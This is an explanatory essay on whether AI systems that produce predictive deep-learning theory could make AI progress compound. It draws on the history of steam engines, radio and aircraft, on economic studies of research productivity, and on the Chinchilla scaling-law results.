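# Automated theory and the pace of AI research: could predictive theory make AI progress self-reinforcing?

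## What is the claim, and what does it mean for theory to lead practice?

Automated theory is machine learning theory that AI systems propose, derive and test, with people in a minor role. Engineers now build AI systems largely by trial and error, and theorists mostly explain afterwards what the engineers have found. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect this to change, but they concede that theory still plays little role in day-to-day practice. If a theory could predict what will work before anyone tries it, and if AI systems could produce that theory, then better AI would yield better theory, which would in turn yield better AI, and the improvements might compound.

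That argument has four premises, and they need some vocabulary first.

### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients that define any such system: an architecture (the chain of simple operations that makes up the function), a dataset of examples, a task, and a learning rule.

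The task takes the form of a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the word that actually came next. Training begins with random parameters. The computer measures the loss on some examples, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

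$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. A full training run repeats this an enormous number of times.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, but someone has to choose its hyperparameters before the run begins. These include the learning rate, the number of examples per step (the batch size), and the network's width and depth. In an interview that the AI company Imbue published alongside the paper, Jamie Simon says a team will typically spend days or weeks training a large model, get a worse result than it hoped for, and suspect the hyperparameters, but lack the resources to try other values at full size.

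An engineer can record every parameter, gradient and loss value in this process, which is far more than a neuroscientist can record from a brain. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, since the ingredients interact in nonlinear ways across a huge number of dimensions and nobody has a simple description of the data. In the same interview, Daniel Kunin points out that a bridge engineer designs the bridge itself, while a machine learning engineer designs a process that produces the model, so the link between a design choice and the finished product is much harder to trace.

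All of this takes compute, the number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs. Training compute goes into the run that produces the final model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, including hyperparameter values, before that run. The mathematician Greg Yang gives an example of how the two compare in the abstract of his talk *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning* (Yang, 2023). He and his collaborators tuned a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using 7% of the compute of the main training run. The result performed about as well, "with some asterisks", as an original GPT-3 model with twice as many parameters.

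Results like that raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the field needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. If both models are trained on the same amount of text, the larger one takes about twice as much compute. Taken at face value, then, 107 units of compute (100 for training and 7 for tuning) achieved what would otherwise have taken roughly 200.

### Explaining, predicting and prescribing

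People can use a theory to explain a result they already have, predict one nobody has seen yet, or prescribe which design to build. A toy model with one parameter shows how much these uses differ.

Let the loss be $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at zero, where $a$ measures how sharply the bowl curves. The slope is $a\theta$, so each training step multiplies $\theta$ by $(1 - \eta a)$. Take $a = 8$, and imagine an engineer who knows none of this and simply tries five learning rates, a procedure known as a sweep:

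| Learning rate | Each step multiplies $\theta$ by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | slow progress |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | steady progress |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | fast progress |
| 0.3 | −1.4 | overshoots, and the error grows |
| 1 | −7 | the error explodes |

The engineer picks 0.1. It is a good choice, it took five runs, and it came with no reason why 0.3 failed.

Theory shows that the error shrinks only if $(1 - \eta a)$ lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate must stay below $2/a$. The best value is $1/a$. With $a = 8$ the limit is 0.25, which explains the failure at 0.3. If the engineer then moves to a bowl ten times as sharp, with $a = 80$, the formula predicts before any run that every rate above 0.025 will fail, including the 0.1 that did best in the sweep. It also gives the best rate, 0.0125, which reaches the bottom in a single step, so the engineer doesn't need a second sweep.

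Explanation is the easiest of the three to achieve, because the theorist knows the answer and can adjust the assumptions until they fit. Prediction is harder because the theorist has to commit to an answer before the result is known, and others can see if it is wrong. Prescription requires more than prediction, because a correct forecast for one design doesn't show whether a different design would do better. But if predictions take little enough compute, a researcher or a machine can make them for thousands of candidate designs and build only the one predicted to perform best.

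Real networks have no single curvature $a$. The curvature differs from one direction to another across billions of parameters, and it changes during training. So far, theory has supplied a hybrid of sweep and formula. On his website, Yang describes hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers set up a tiny version of the network and the large one according to a rule from theory, run the sweep on the tiny one, where it takes little compute, and then use the best values in the large one.

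Prediction does not always need explanation. Simon mentions in the Imbue interview that large laboratories have teams that measure how the best value of one hyperparameter changes with another. These teams plot the measurements, read an exponent off the graph and extrapolate. He regards this as an early form of theory, and it counts as predictive theory here because it gives numbers for a choice nobody has tried. But a fitted curve doesn't show where it stops holding. A derivation at least has stated assumptions, so an engineer with a new architecture can check whether they still apply.

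Theory leads practice when it identifies designs before anyone finds them by trial, and it lags when it explains designs already in use. *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that almost all deep learning theory lags, and that its main use has been to "retrodict known empirical phenomena", that is, to derive what experimenters had already seen. The reviewer allows one notable exception, the rules for scaling hyperparameters, but argues that engineers could have found even those by experiment or with rough toy models. This standard is demanding but fair, because theory that leads practice speeds up research only if it produces results sooner or with fewer resources than trial would have.

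### The four premises

Written out, the claim runs as follows.

1. Theory can predict AI systems well enough for engineers to choose designs before trials.
2. AI systems can produce such theory faster than people can.
3. Research led by theory beats trial and error done by machines.
4. The gains feed back strongly enough to outrun diminishing returns and limits on compute.

The first premise is about neural networks and mathematics, regardless of who does the mathematics. It could be false if training is so complex that no calculation much shorter than the run itself can predict the result. Simon and colleagues, who call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", reply that a theory of training can aim at coarse averages, just as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. But those averages may not be the ones engineers need. An engineer who can forecast the loss may still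 not know whether the model will write working code, and may need to know that to choose between two designs.

Premise 2 depends partly on how good AI systems are at mathematics. It also depends on testing, because checking a predictive theory about large models takes training runs. An AI system might derive a hundred candidate theories in an afternoon, but each would still need experiments to test it.

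The third premise requires theory to beat the best search that machines can carry out without it. Both can change, and the search keeps improving.

Premise 4 separates a one-off gain from a compounding one. In Yang's example, if theory eliminated tuning altogether, the laboratory would save 7 units out of 107, about 6.5%, on each model, but the saving would not grow. For gains to compound, the AI systems produced by better methods must be better at finding the next improvement, by enough to make up for that improvement being harder to find. Economists express this balance as a ratio, the returns to research effort or $r$. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below. If the loop held without additional hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, a large acceleration caused by AI systems improving AI software.

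The premises can fail separately, with different results. If only the first holds, people get a useful engineering science, but it develops only as fast as people can do the research. If the first three hold and the fourth does not, AI research speeds up, perhaps greatly, and then either stays at the new speed or slows again. If the first fails, AI research might still accelerate by a route that needs no theory.

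### The more common claim

Most people who talk about AI speeding up AI research have that other route in mind. AI systems write the code, launch the experiments, read the results and try again. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter on machine learning, describes a small example by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that works without any theory. An AI agent receives a working script for training a language model. It edits the script, trains for exactly five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Karpathy still sets the metric, the time budget and the initial research program.

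The same newsletter reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He bases this forecast on coding benchmarks, measures of how long a task AI systems can complete, and their skill at running experiments. His argument does not depend on further progress in deep learning theory.

Automated labour and predictive theory would speed up research in different ways. Suppose a laboratory has experiment compute $E$, each trial uses $c$ of it, and a fraction $p$ of trials finds an improvement worth keeping. The laboratory then finds $pE/c$ improvements. With enough compute for 1,000 trials and a success rate of 1%, it finds 10. Agents that write code and run experiments day and night let the laboratory use all of $E$ without waiting for human labour, but after that, more labour of the same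 kind adds nothing. Theory could raise $p$ and lower $c$. If researchers could use it to rule out nine in ten candidates before testing, without discarding any that would have worked, $p$ would rise from 1% to 10% and the same compute would yield 100 improvements. If theory also showed how to predict a large model's behaviour from a small one, $c$ would fall.

Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, offers a general model (Jones 2025). In it, how much AI accelerates a field of research depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The common claim is mostly about the share and the productivity. The claim about theory adds a way to ease one bottleneck, the resources needed to find things out by experiment.

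The distinction between theory and automated experiment is less clear in practice. An agent that has run ten thousand trials may get good at guessing which edits will work, which raises $p$ without a theory that anyone could write down. Theory and automated experiment can also help each other. Karpathy's agent learns what helps a model trained for five minutes, and somebody then has to judge whether the same change will help a model that trains for months. A rule for carrying results from small models to large ones would help, and theorists have been trying to supply one.

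### Where the idea comes from

Both claims derive from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

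People usually quote the argument without the theory that came with it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. As a start, he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" So he expected people to produce the theory at first and machines to produce it afterwards, which comes close to premises 1 and 2.

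Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's most capable systems do, though engineers built them without the understanding of the brain that he thought necessary. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good also wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In premise 4, he writes "unquestionably" instead of giving an argument. His syllogism establishes that a better designer could build a better machine, but it leaves open whether each round of improvement would be as large as the last, or come as quickly.

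Greg Yang supplied most of the modern version. In July 2023 he left Microsoft Research to co-found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk’s new AI company aims to ‘understand the universe’* (2023) quotes his post from the day of the announcement, in which he wrote that developing the "theory of everything" for large neural networks would be "central to taking AI to the next level". On his website, Yang says more specifically that this theory should give the optimal way to scale up neural networks and an understanding of them robust enough to guide work on safety. The first of these is prescription, in the same sense as the learning-rate formula.

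Yang says less than people might assume about AI improving the theory in return. The post does say that, conversely, this AI will enable everyone to understand "our mathematical universe in ways unimaginable before". At the company's launch talk, according to a rough transcript on Readwise, he hoped for an AI as good as himself, or better, at creating new mathematics and new science. He also compared the state of the field to physics at the turn of the twentieth century, a comparison that McBride and Metz (2023) also report in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*. He did not say in either place that AI would extend the theory behind it, although this would be a short step, since the mathematics of neural networks is part of mathematics. Rouse, writing for Techopedia, reports that he sought help with the theory by inviting mathematicians and theorists to contact him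 directly.

Few sources explicitly state the whole claim, but half of it is easier to find. Facebook AI (2021), announcing a book by the physicists Sho Yaida and Dan Roberts and the mathematician Boris Hanin, predicted that designers of networks would be able to "pick optimal hyperparameters without any training" and that practice grounded in theory could accelerate AI research. This is an optimistic version of premise 1, since the book mostly covers the simplest kind of deep network, and it concerns theory developed by humans. Simon and colleagues discuss automated research when they consider the objection that there is no need to build a theory if AI systems will soon do all the work. According to *Quick Paper Review*, they answer that theory is already useful, that a period of human research with AI assistance will come first, and that theory may help people oversee AI systems more capable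 than themselves. Those answers don't include the possibility that AI-made theory would make AI progress self-reinforcing.

These writers do all appeal to history. Facebook AI opened its announcement with the steam engine, which inventors built and improved for decades without knowing why it worked. According to Facebook AI, the engine improved rapidly once they understood the principles of heat engines.

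## Did other technologies advance faster once theory led them?

### Steam engines and thermodynamics

The steam engine only partly supports Facebook AI's account. Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially useful one in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Nobody had a theory of heat engines yet, but the physics of air pressure was already decades old. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the steam engine as an example of a technique that improved thanks to the science of its day (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

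Most of the improvement over the next century came from measurement and trial. In 1765 James Watt realised that Newcomen's engine wasted steam by reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he moved the condensing to a separate vessel. From 1811 mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly figures for the work each engine did per bushel of coal. Anyone could see which designs did best and copy them, and the average work per bushel roughly tripled by the mid-1840s. Newcomen's engine had turned about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into useful work. The best Cornish engine reached about 12% in a test in 1835, though a typical one reached perhaps half that.

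Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, had published the beginnings of a theory in 1824. Engineers took little notice, and it was around 1850 that William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius built his idea into thermodynamics. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no heat engine can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

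Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and condenses it at 40°C can turn at most 16% of its heat into work, however well it is built. Steam at 180°C raises the limit to 31%, and burning gas at 1,500°C raises it to 82%. A Cornish engineer could learn by trial that hotter, high-pressure steam saved coal, but not how much more efficient an engine could become, or that burning the fuel inside the cylinder might save far more.

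Rudolf Diesel started from that theory. He published his design in 1893 and then spent four years making it work. He had to abandon the cycle he had calculated because it needed pressures that no engine of the time could withstand, but his 1897 engine reached about 26% efficiency, well above the steam engines of its day. He took his direction from theory but still needed a good deal of trial and error to build the engine.

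Engine efficiency rose faster, in relative terms, before engineers had the theory of thermodynamics than after, which weakens the analogy with AI. From 1712 to the Cornish test of 1835, the best efficiency rose 24-fold, or about 2.6% a year. The best gas-fired power stations now exceed 60%, a further fivefold rise in about 190 years, or 0.9% a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to theory, because efficiency cannot pass 100% and gains get harder near the limit. It also leaves out other machines that thermodynamics led to, such as industrial refrigerators.

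### The battery, Maxwell's equations and radio

Tomaso Poggio, who directs MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), offers the history of electricity as "a kind of metaphor" for what may happen with machine learning, though he stops short of comparing the two directly. In the 2020 CBMM panel discussion *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?*, he begins with the battery, which Alessandro Volta published in 1800. Until then experimenters had only sparks lasting microseconds, and the battery gave them a current they could study. People went on to build telegraphs, generators and motors without knowing what electricity was. James Clerk Maxwell supplied the theory some 60 years later, and Poggio says "real progress" started then, with radio, electric light, transformers and eventually computers.

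His dates are correct, but he credits Maxwell with too much. Engineers had useful partial theories long before they had a complete one. Georg Ohm published his law relating voltage to current in 1827, and Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces a current, the principle of both the generator and the transformer. Inventors developed the light bulb largely by testing one filament material after another.

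One of those partial theories could have prevented an expensive failure. In 1855 Thomson published a calculation showing that the delay of a signal in an undersea cable grows with the square of the cable's length, so signals blur a hundred times as much in a cable ten times as long. The remedy was a thicker copper core, better insulation and a very sensitive receiver. Wildman Whitehouse, the electrician of the Atlantic Telegraph Company, rejected the law because of his own tests. The company laid a thin cable in 1858, Whitehouse drove it at about 2,000 volts, and it failed within weeks, though poor manufacture probably contributed. The cable that succeeded in 1866 had nearly three times as much copper per mile. Trial and error was a poor method because each trial required another cable across an ocean, much as a full-size training run is an expensive way to test one hyperparameter.

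Radio is a better example of what Maxwell's own theory added. The equations he published in 1865 implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in 1887 and 1888, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a patent on wireless telegraphy in 1896. Working without the theory, David Hughes had picked up signals from a spark transmitter as he walked down a London street in 1879, but leading scientists of the Royal Society attributed them to ordinary induction, and he did not pursue the matter.

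Oliver Heaviside, who recast Maxwell's equations into the form now in use, took the theory as far as prescription. Speech on long telephone lines became garbled because different frequencies faded and travelled differently. Heaviside showed in 1887 that the distortion disappears if

$$\frac{R}{L} = \frac{G}{C}$$

where $R$ is the line's resistance, $L$ its inductance (its tendency to oppose changes in current), $G$ the leakage through its insulation and $C$ its capacitance, each per unit length. On real lines the left side was much too large, so he proposed adding inductance. The chief electrician of the British Post Office believed inductance was harmful and opposed him. American engineers installed coils on working lines in 1900, and these roughly doubled the distance over which people could talk.

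The theory could also mislead. Physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and miss any receiver far beyond the horizon. Marconi tried to send a signal across the Atlantic anyway and reported success in 1901. A year later Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly suggested that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects the waves.

### Aircraft and aerodynamics

When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, they had no usable theory of wings. Mathematicians had studied ideal, frictionless fluids since the eighteenth century, but their equations gave the absurd result that a body moving steadily through air meets no resistance. The Wrights relied instead on a formula with measured coefficients:

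$$\text{Lift} = k \, S \, V^2 \, C_L$$

Here $S$ is the wing's area, $V$ the airspeed, $C_L$ a number for the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ a coefficient for air pressure. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They concluded that $k$ was nearer 0.0033 than the 0.005 engineers had long used. The old value alone inflated the expected lift by half. They also built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings. This was still trial and error, but each model took minutes to make, and the tests let them choose a wing before building the next glider.

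Results from small models are only as reliable as the rule used to scale them up, and they later misled aircraft designers. Air flows differently around a small, slow wing than around a large, fast one, so thin wings looked best in early wind tunnels. Most builders used thin wings until 1917, when tests in a larger tunnel at Göttingen showed that thick wings performed better at full size.

Ludwig Prandtl, who ran the Göttingen laboratory, published a theory of real, finite wings in 1918. It gave designers a formula for the drag that a wing suffers as a by-product of lift. For the best distribution of lift along the wing, this is

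$$C_D = \frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}$$

where $A$ is the square of the wingspan divided by the wing's area. Doubling $A$ halves the drag at the same lift coefficient. Designers could now weigh a longer, narrower wing against its extra weight on paper, where before they would have needed a new model for every plan.

Swept-back wings are a clearer case of theory leading practice. In 1935 Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist, argued that only the airflow at right angles to a wing's leading edge determines when shock waves form. A wing swept back by 35° therefore forms shock waves as if it were flying 18% slower, since $\cos 35° \approx 0.82$. No aircraft then flew fast enough to need swept wings. The prototypes of the American F-86 fighter and B-47 bomber, both with wings swept by about 35°, first flew in 1947.

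### Mokyr on why techniques stop improving

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives a general account of such cases in *The Gifts of Athena*. He separates propositional knowledge, about how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, or instructions for making or doing something. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which he calls its "epistemic base". When that base is narrow, people may find a recipe that works without knowing how to extend it.

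Edward Jenner discovered in 1796 that cowpox protects people against smallpox, but no further vaccines followed until germ theory, most of a century later. *The New Knowledge Economy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, attributes the delay to a lack of underlying knowledge to guide the search. Mokyr's *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy", which produced many inventions but little sustained growth. He concedes that such statements are provocative, since it is hard to define how little people knew.

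Understanding why things work also helps inventors avoid ideas that can't work. Postrel, in *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity*, quotes Mokyr's remark that people who lack this understanding "do not know what will not work", and so waste effort on things like perpetual-motion machines. Ruling out nine in ten candidate designs before testing them has the same benefit. Mokyr also argues that once theory and technique improve each other, growth can continue, whereas earlier bursts of invention died out.

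The Cornish engines fit poorly with a strict version of this account, because they kept improving for decades on a narrow base of knowledge. Mokyr helps explain why in a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, where he writes that progress came "not just" from knowing more but also from "better and cheaper access to the knowledge base". The Cornish engineers had excellent access to each other's results. An AI laboratory that records every experiment and makes the records easy for its agents to search would have the same advantage, even without a theory.

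### When science helps inventors

Mokyr's evidence is historical, so he cannot separate the effect of theory from the Industrial Revolution's many other causes. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, tested a narrower idea on patents. They treat invention as a search through combinations of components. They propose that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, eliminates fruitless paths, and gives them a reason to persist when early results are bad, as Diesel did. They expected science to help most when the components are highly coupled, so that changing one alters how the others perform.

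MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* compares innovation to climbing. When a product is made of modular parts, the terrain is gentle hills, and a company can keep climbing by improving one part at a time. Tightly coupled parts create craggy terrain, where a small step in any direction may lead down and a map helps a company reach a high peak.

Fleming and Sorenson measured coupling using the subclasses by which the US patent office sorts technologies. They scored each subclass by dividing the number of other subclasses that inventors had already combined with it by the number of earlier patents in it. A subclass with 100 earlier patents that had been combined with 80 others scores 0.8. If it had been combined with only 10 others, it would score 0.1, which suggests that it is hard to combine. A patent's interdependence is the number of its subclasses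 divided by the sum of their scores. A patent with two subclasses that each score 0.8 has an interdependence of 2/1.6, or 1.25, while a patent with two that each score 0.1 has an interdependence of 2/0.2, or 10.

In a study of roughly 17,000 US patents granted in 1990, researchers checked which ones cited scientific literature and used citations from later patents as a sign of usefulness. Patents that cited science tended to be more useful mainly when the invention's components were highly interdependent, and there was little difference when the components were loosely coupled.

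If that result carries over, neural networks are a promising place for theory, since Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the subject to ingredients that interact in nonlinear ways. But the finding is a correlation. Inventors who cite papers may simply be better at hard problems, and patents don't record failed searches, which theory should be most useful for avoiding. The study also concerns human inventors, who can test few combinations. A machine that can run thousands of trials may manage with weaker theory, even when the ingredients interact strongly.

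### Science first, or technology first?

The linear model holds that basic science comes first, and that applied research and then products follow from it. Most accounts trace it to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the US president, which argued for public funding of basic research. Critics of the model point to cases like steam power, where thermodynamics grew out of Carnot's study of engines that already worked. In *Science as a map of unfamiliar terrain*, Clancy accepts that more science leads to more technology, but notes that only a minority of new technologies rely on science directly.

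Two American studies from the 1960s show that the answer depends heavily on the method. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced about 700 research advances behind 20 weapons systems, and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. The National Science Foundation responded with TRACES, which followed five civilian innovations back over a longer period and found that about 70% of the key events were research done with no particular application in mind. Much of the difference comes from how far back each study looked, since basic science seems far more important over 50 years than over 20.

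In machine learning itself, theory began to guide practice and then lost that role. In the CBMM discussion in October 2020, the learning theorist Lorenzo Rosasco recalled that about 15 years earlier the methods in practical use were simple enough to analyse, and the mathematics could to some extent inform their design. Deep learning then replaced them with methods that were more successful but much harder to study, and he was "not sure" that the new theory was useful for deep learning. Poggio expected a theory "very, very soon", but six years later theory still plays little part in day-to-day practice.

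The claim about automated theory can still hold, since it doesn't require theory to come before all practice. But these cases are evidence against expecting a machine to derive good designs from first principles. Some of the theory above, such as Heaviside's work on telephone lines, addressed problems engineers had already run into, and even the successful predictions took years to become working devices.

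These analogies may also be too favorable, since steam, radio and flight all ended up with compact theories from physics. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, describe chemistry, biology and medicine as "patchwork sciences", in which researchers keep many partial theories and choose between them by experience. The Schrödinger equation governs how molecules behave, yet chemists predict reactions with local rules about bonds and electrons. A theory of deep learning might be a similar patchwork. It could still be useful, but a person or an AI system would have to judge which part applies to each new design.

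### Speed, and whether the gains compounded

The time from a prediction to a working design that used it varied widely.

| Prediction | Working design | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Carnot's limit, 1824 | Diesel's engine, 1897 | 73 |
| Thomson's cable law, 1855 | Lasting Atlantic cable, 1866 | 11 |
| Maxwell's waves, 1865 | Marconi's wireless patent, 1896 | 31 |
| Heaviside's telephone line, 1887 | Coils on working lines, 1900 | 13 |
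| Busemann's swept wing, 1935 | Swept-wing jets, 1947 | 12 |

The gaps were shorter for narrow theories, each about one kind of thing to build (a cable, a telephone line or a wing), and longer for general theories, for which somebody first had to think of a use. All five examples are successes, so they cannot show how often a prediction produced nothing useful. AI researchers can test an idea in software within days, which should shorten the gaps considerably, but wider benefits may still take longer. Mullainathan and Rambachan recall that replacing steam engines with electric motors brought factories little gain until owners built new ones laid out to suit electric power.

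A short gap would not by itself make the gains compound. In aviation, theory helped engineers pass the speed of sound, but speeds later stopped rising. Airliners cruise no faster today than in the late 1950s, and the speed record for a piloted jet aircraft dates from 1976. Fuel costs and noise were much of the reason, so the plateau doesn't show that aerodynamic theory had nothing more to offer. It does show that a technology can stop improving on a given measure even when its theory is excellent.

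Economic growth as a whole offers a more favourable case. Mokyr estimates that growth rose from 0.15% to 0.20% a year before the Industrial Revolution to 1.5% or more afterwards, at least a 7.5-fold increase. If he is right that feedback between theory and technique caused the increase, it is the largest effect anyone has attributed to that feedback. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes science and technology as building on each other in an endless cycle, but it reports that growth in Sweden and the United Kingdom has been around 1.5% a year over the past 200 years. The feedback sustained a higher rate of growth but did not keep raising it.

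Even keeping a technology improving at a steady rate has taken more and more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the US economy, the paper estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Economists include this pattern in growth models as diminishing returns.

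Semiconductors are a difficult case for the idea that theory makes progress self-reinforcing. Physicists had a quantum theory of semiconductors in the 1930s, before the first transistor in 1947, and chip designers have relied on predictive models ever since. Engineers also design new chips with software that runs on earlier ones, which creates a feedback loop, but the field still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep the same pace.

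Guzey, who examined the paper, notes that its main contribution rests on three case studies of narrow areas of research. According to the blog Nintil, though, the pattern also appears outside the United States, and a 2020 follow-up using the same method reached a similar conclusion. A more basic limitation is that the data have no comparison group. Without solid-state physics, the same progress might have needed 100 times as many researchers, or been impossible, so the decline is compatible with theory having helped enormously.

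The data do show that theory and better tools were not enough, in this field, to make each advance easier than the one before. But people still did most of the research, and their number grew only as fast as companies could train and pay them. Better steam engines did not make physicists better at their work, and faster chips helped engineers but did not replace them. If AI systems could do the theoretical work themselves, each improvement would also add to the supply of researchers, a feedback that none of these technologies had.

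## Where has theory already told engineers how to train neural networks?

Few theories let engineers predict training results. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, names two that extrapolate well. Scaling laws forecast a large model's loss from small ones, and the theory of very wide networks shows how settings such as the learning rate should change as a network grows. Simon and colleagues also credit theory with motivating new optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates. Theory clearly came first only for wide networks. Scaling laws began as measurements, and for Muon, the best-known of the new optimizers, it is hard to separate the contributions of theory and of trial and error.

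### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla test

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a large model on a little text and a smaller model on more. Researchers count text in tokens (words or word fragments). Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the network computes its output, and about four more when the computer works out the gradient. On a fixed budget, doubling the model therefore halves the text.

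In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the final losses of more than 400 models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the measurements.

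To find the best split, substitute $D = C/6N$ into the formula and set the slope with respect to $N$ to zero. This gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss by as much as giving up 1% of the text would raise it. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

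If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the best model size and the best amount of training text both grow as the square root of compute. A laboratory with 100 times the compute should then train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

This contradicted the rule laboratories had been using. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded in 2020 that model size should grow as $C^{0.73}$, so a laboratory with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Laboratories then trained very large models on little text. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter.

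DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

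The formula shows what Gopher had done wrong. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for C4, a public collection of web text, with $\alpha = \beta \approx 0.353$. Putting both models into that version gives these values:

| Model | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.048 | 0.133 | 2.050 |
| Chinchilla | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.025 |

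DeepMind trained on different text, so the losses are only illustrative. In these estimates, a shortage of text raised Gopher's loss almost three times as much as its limited size did, while the two effects are nearly equal for Chinchilla, as the derivation requires.

The constants DeepMind originally published were wrong because its fitting software had stopped too early. For Gopher's budget they implied a model of 40 billion parameters, trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had also estimated the best size more directly, by training models of many sizes with the same compute and picking the one with the lowest loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* notes that this method gave 73 billion parameters on C4, and the paper's own refit gives 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered DeepMind's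 data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The exponent $\beta$ rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which made the formula agree with DeepMind's other estimates. They also calculated that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify the precision it had claimed. Chinchilla's size was still well chosen because DeepMind had not relied on the formula alone.

Researchers disagree about why the 2020 rule was so far off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old rule and then removed the difference step by step. They traced it to how Kaplan's team counted the output layer's compute, to a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and to hyperparameters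 that nobody retuned for each size. If they are right, badly tuned small experiments distorted the rule laboratories used to size their largest models.

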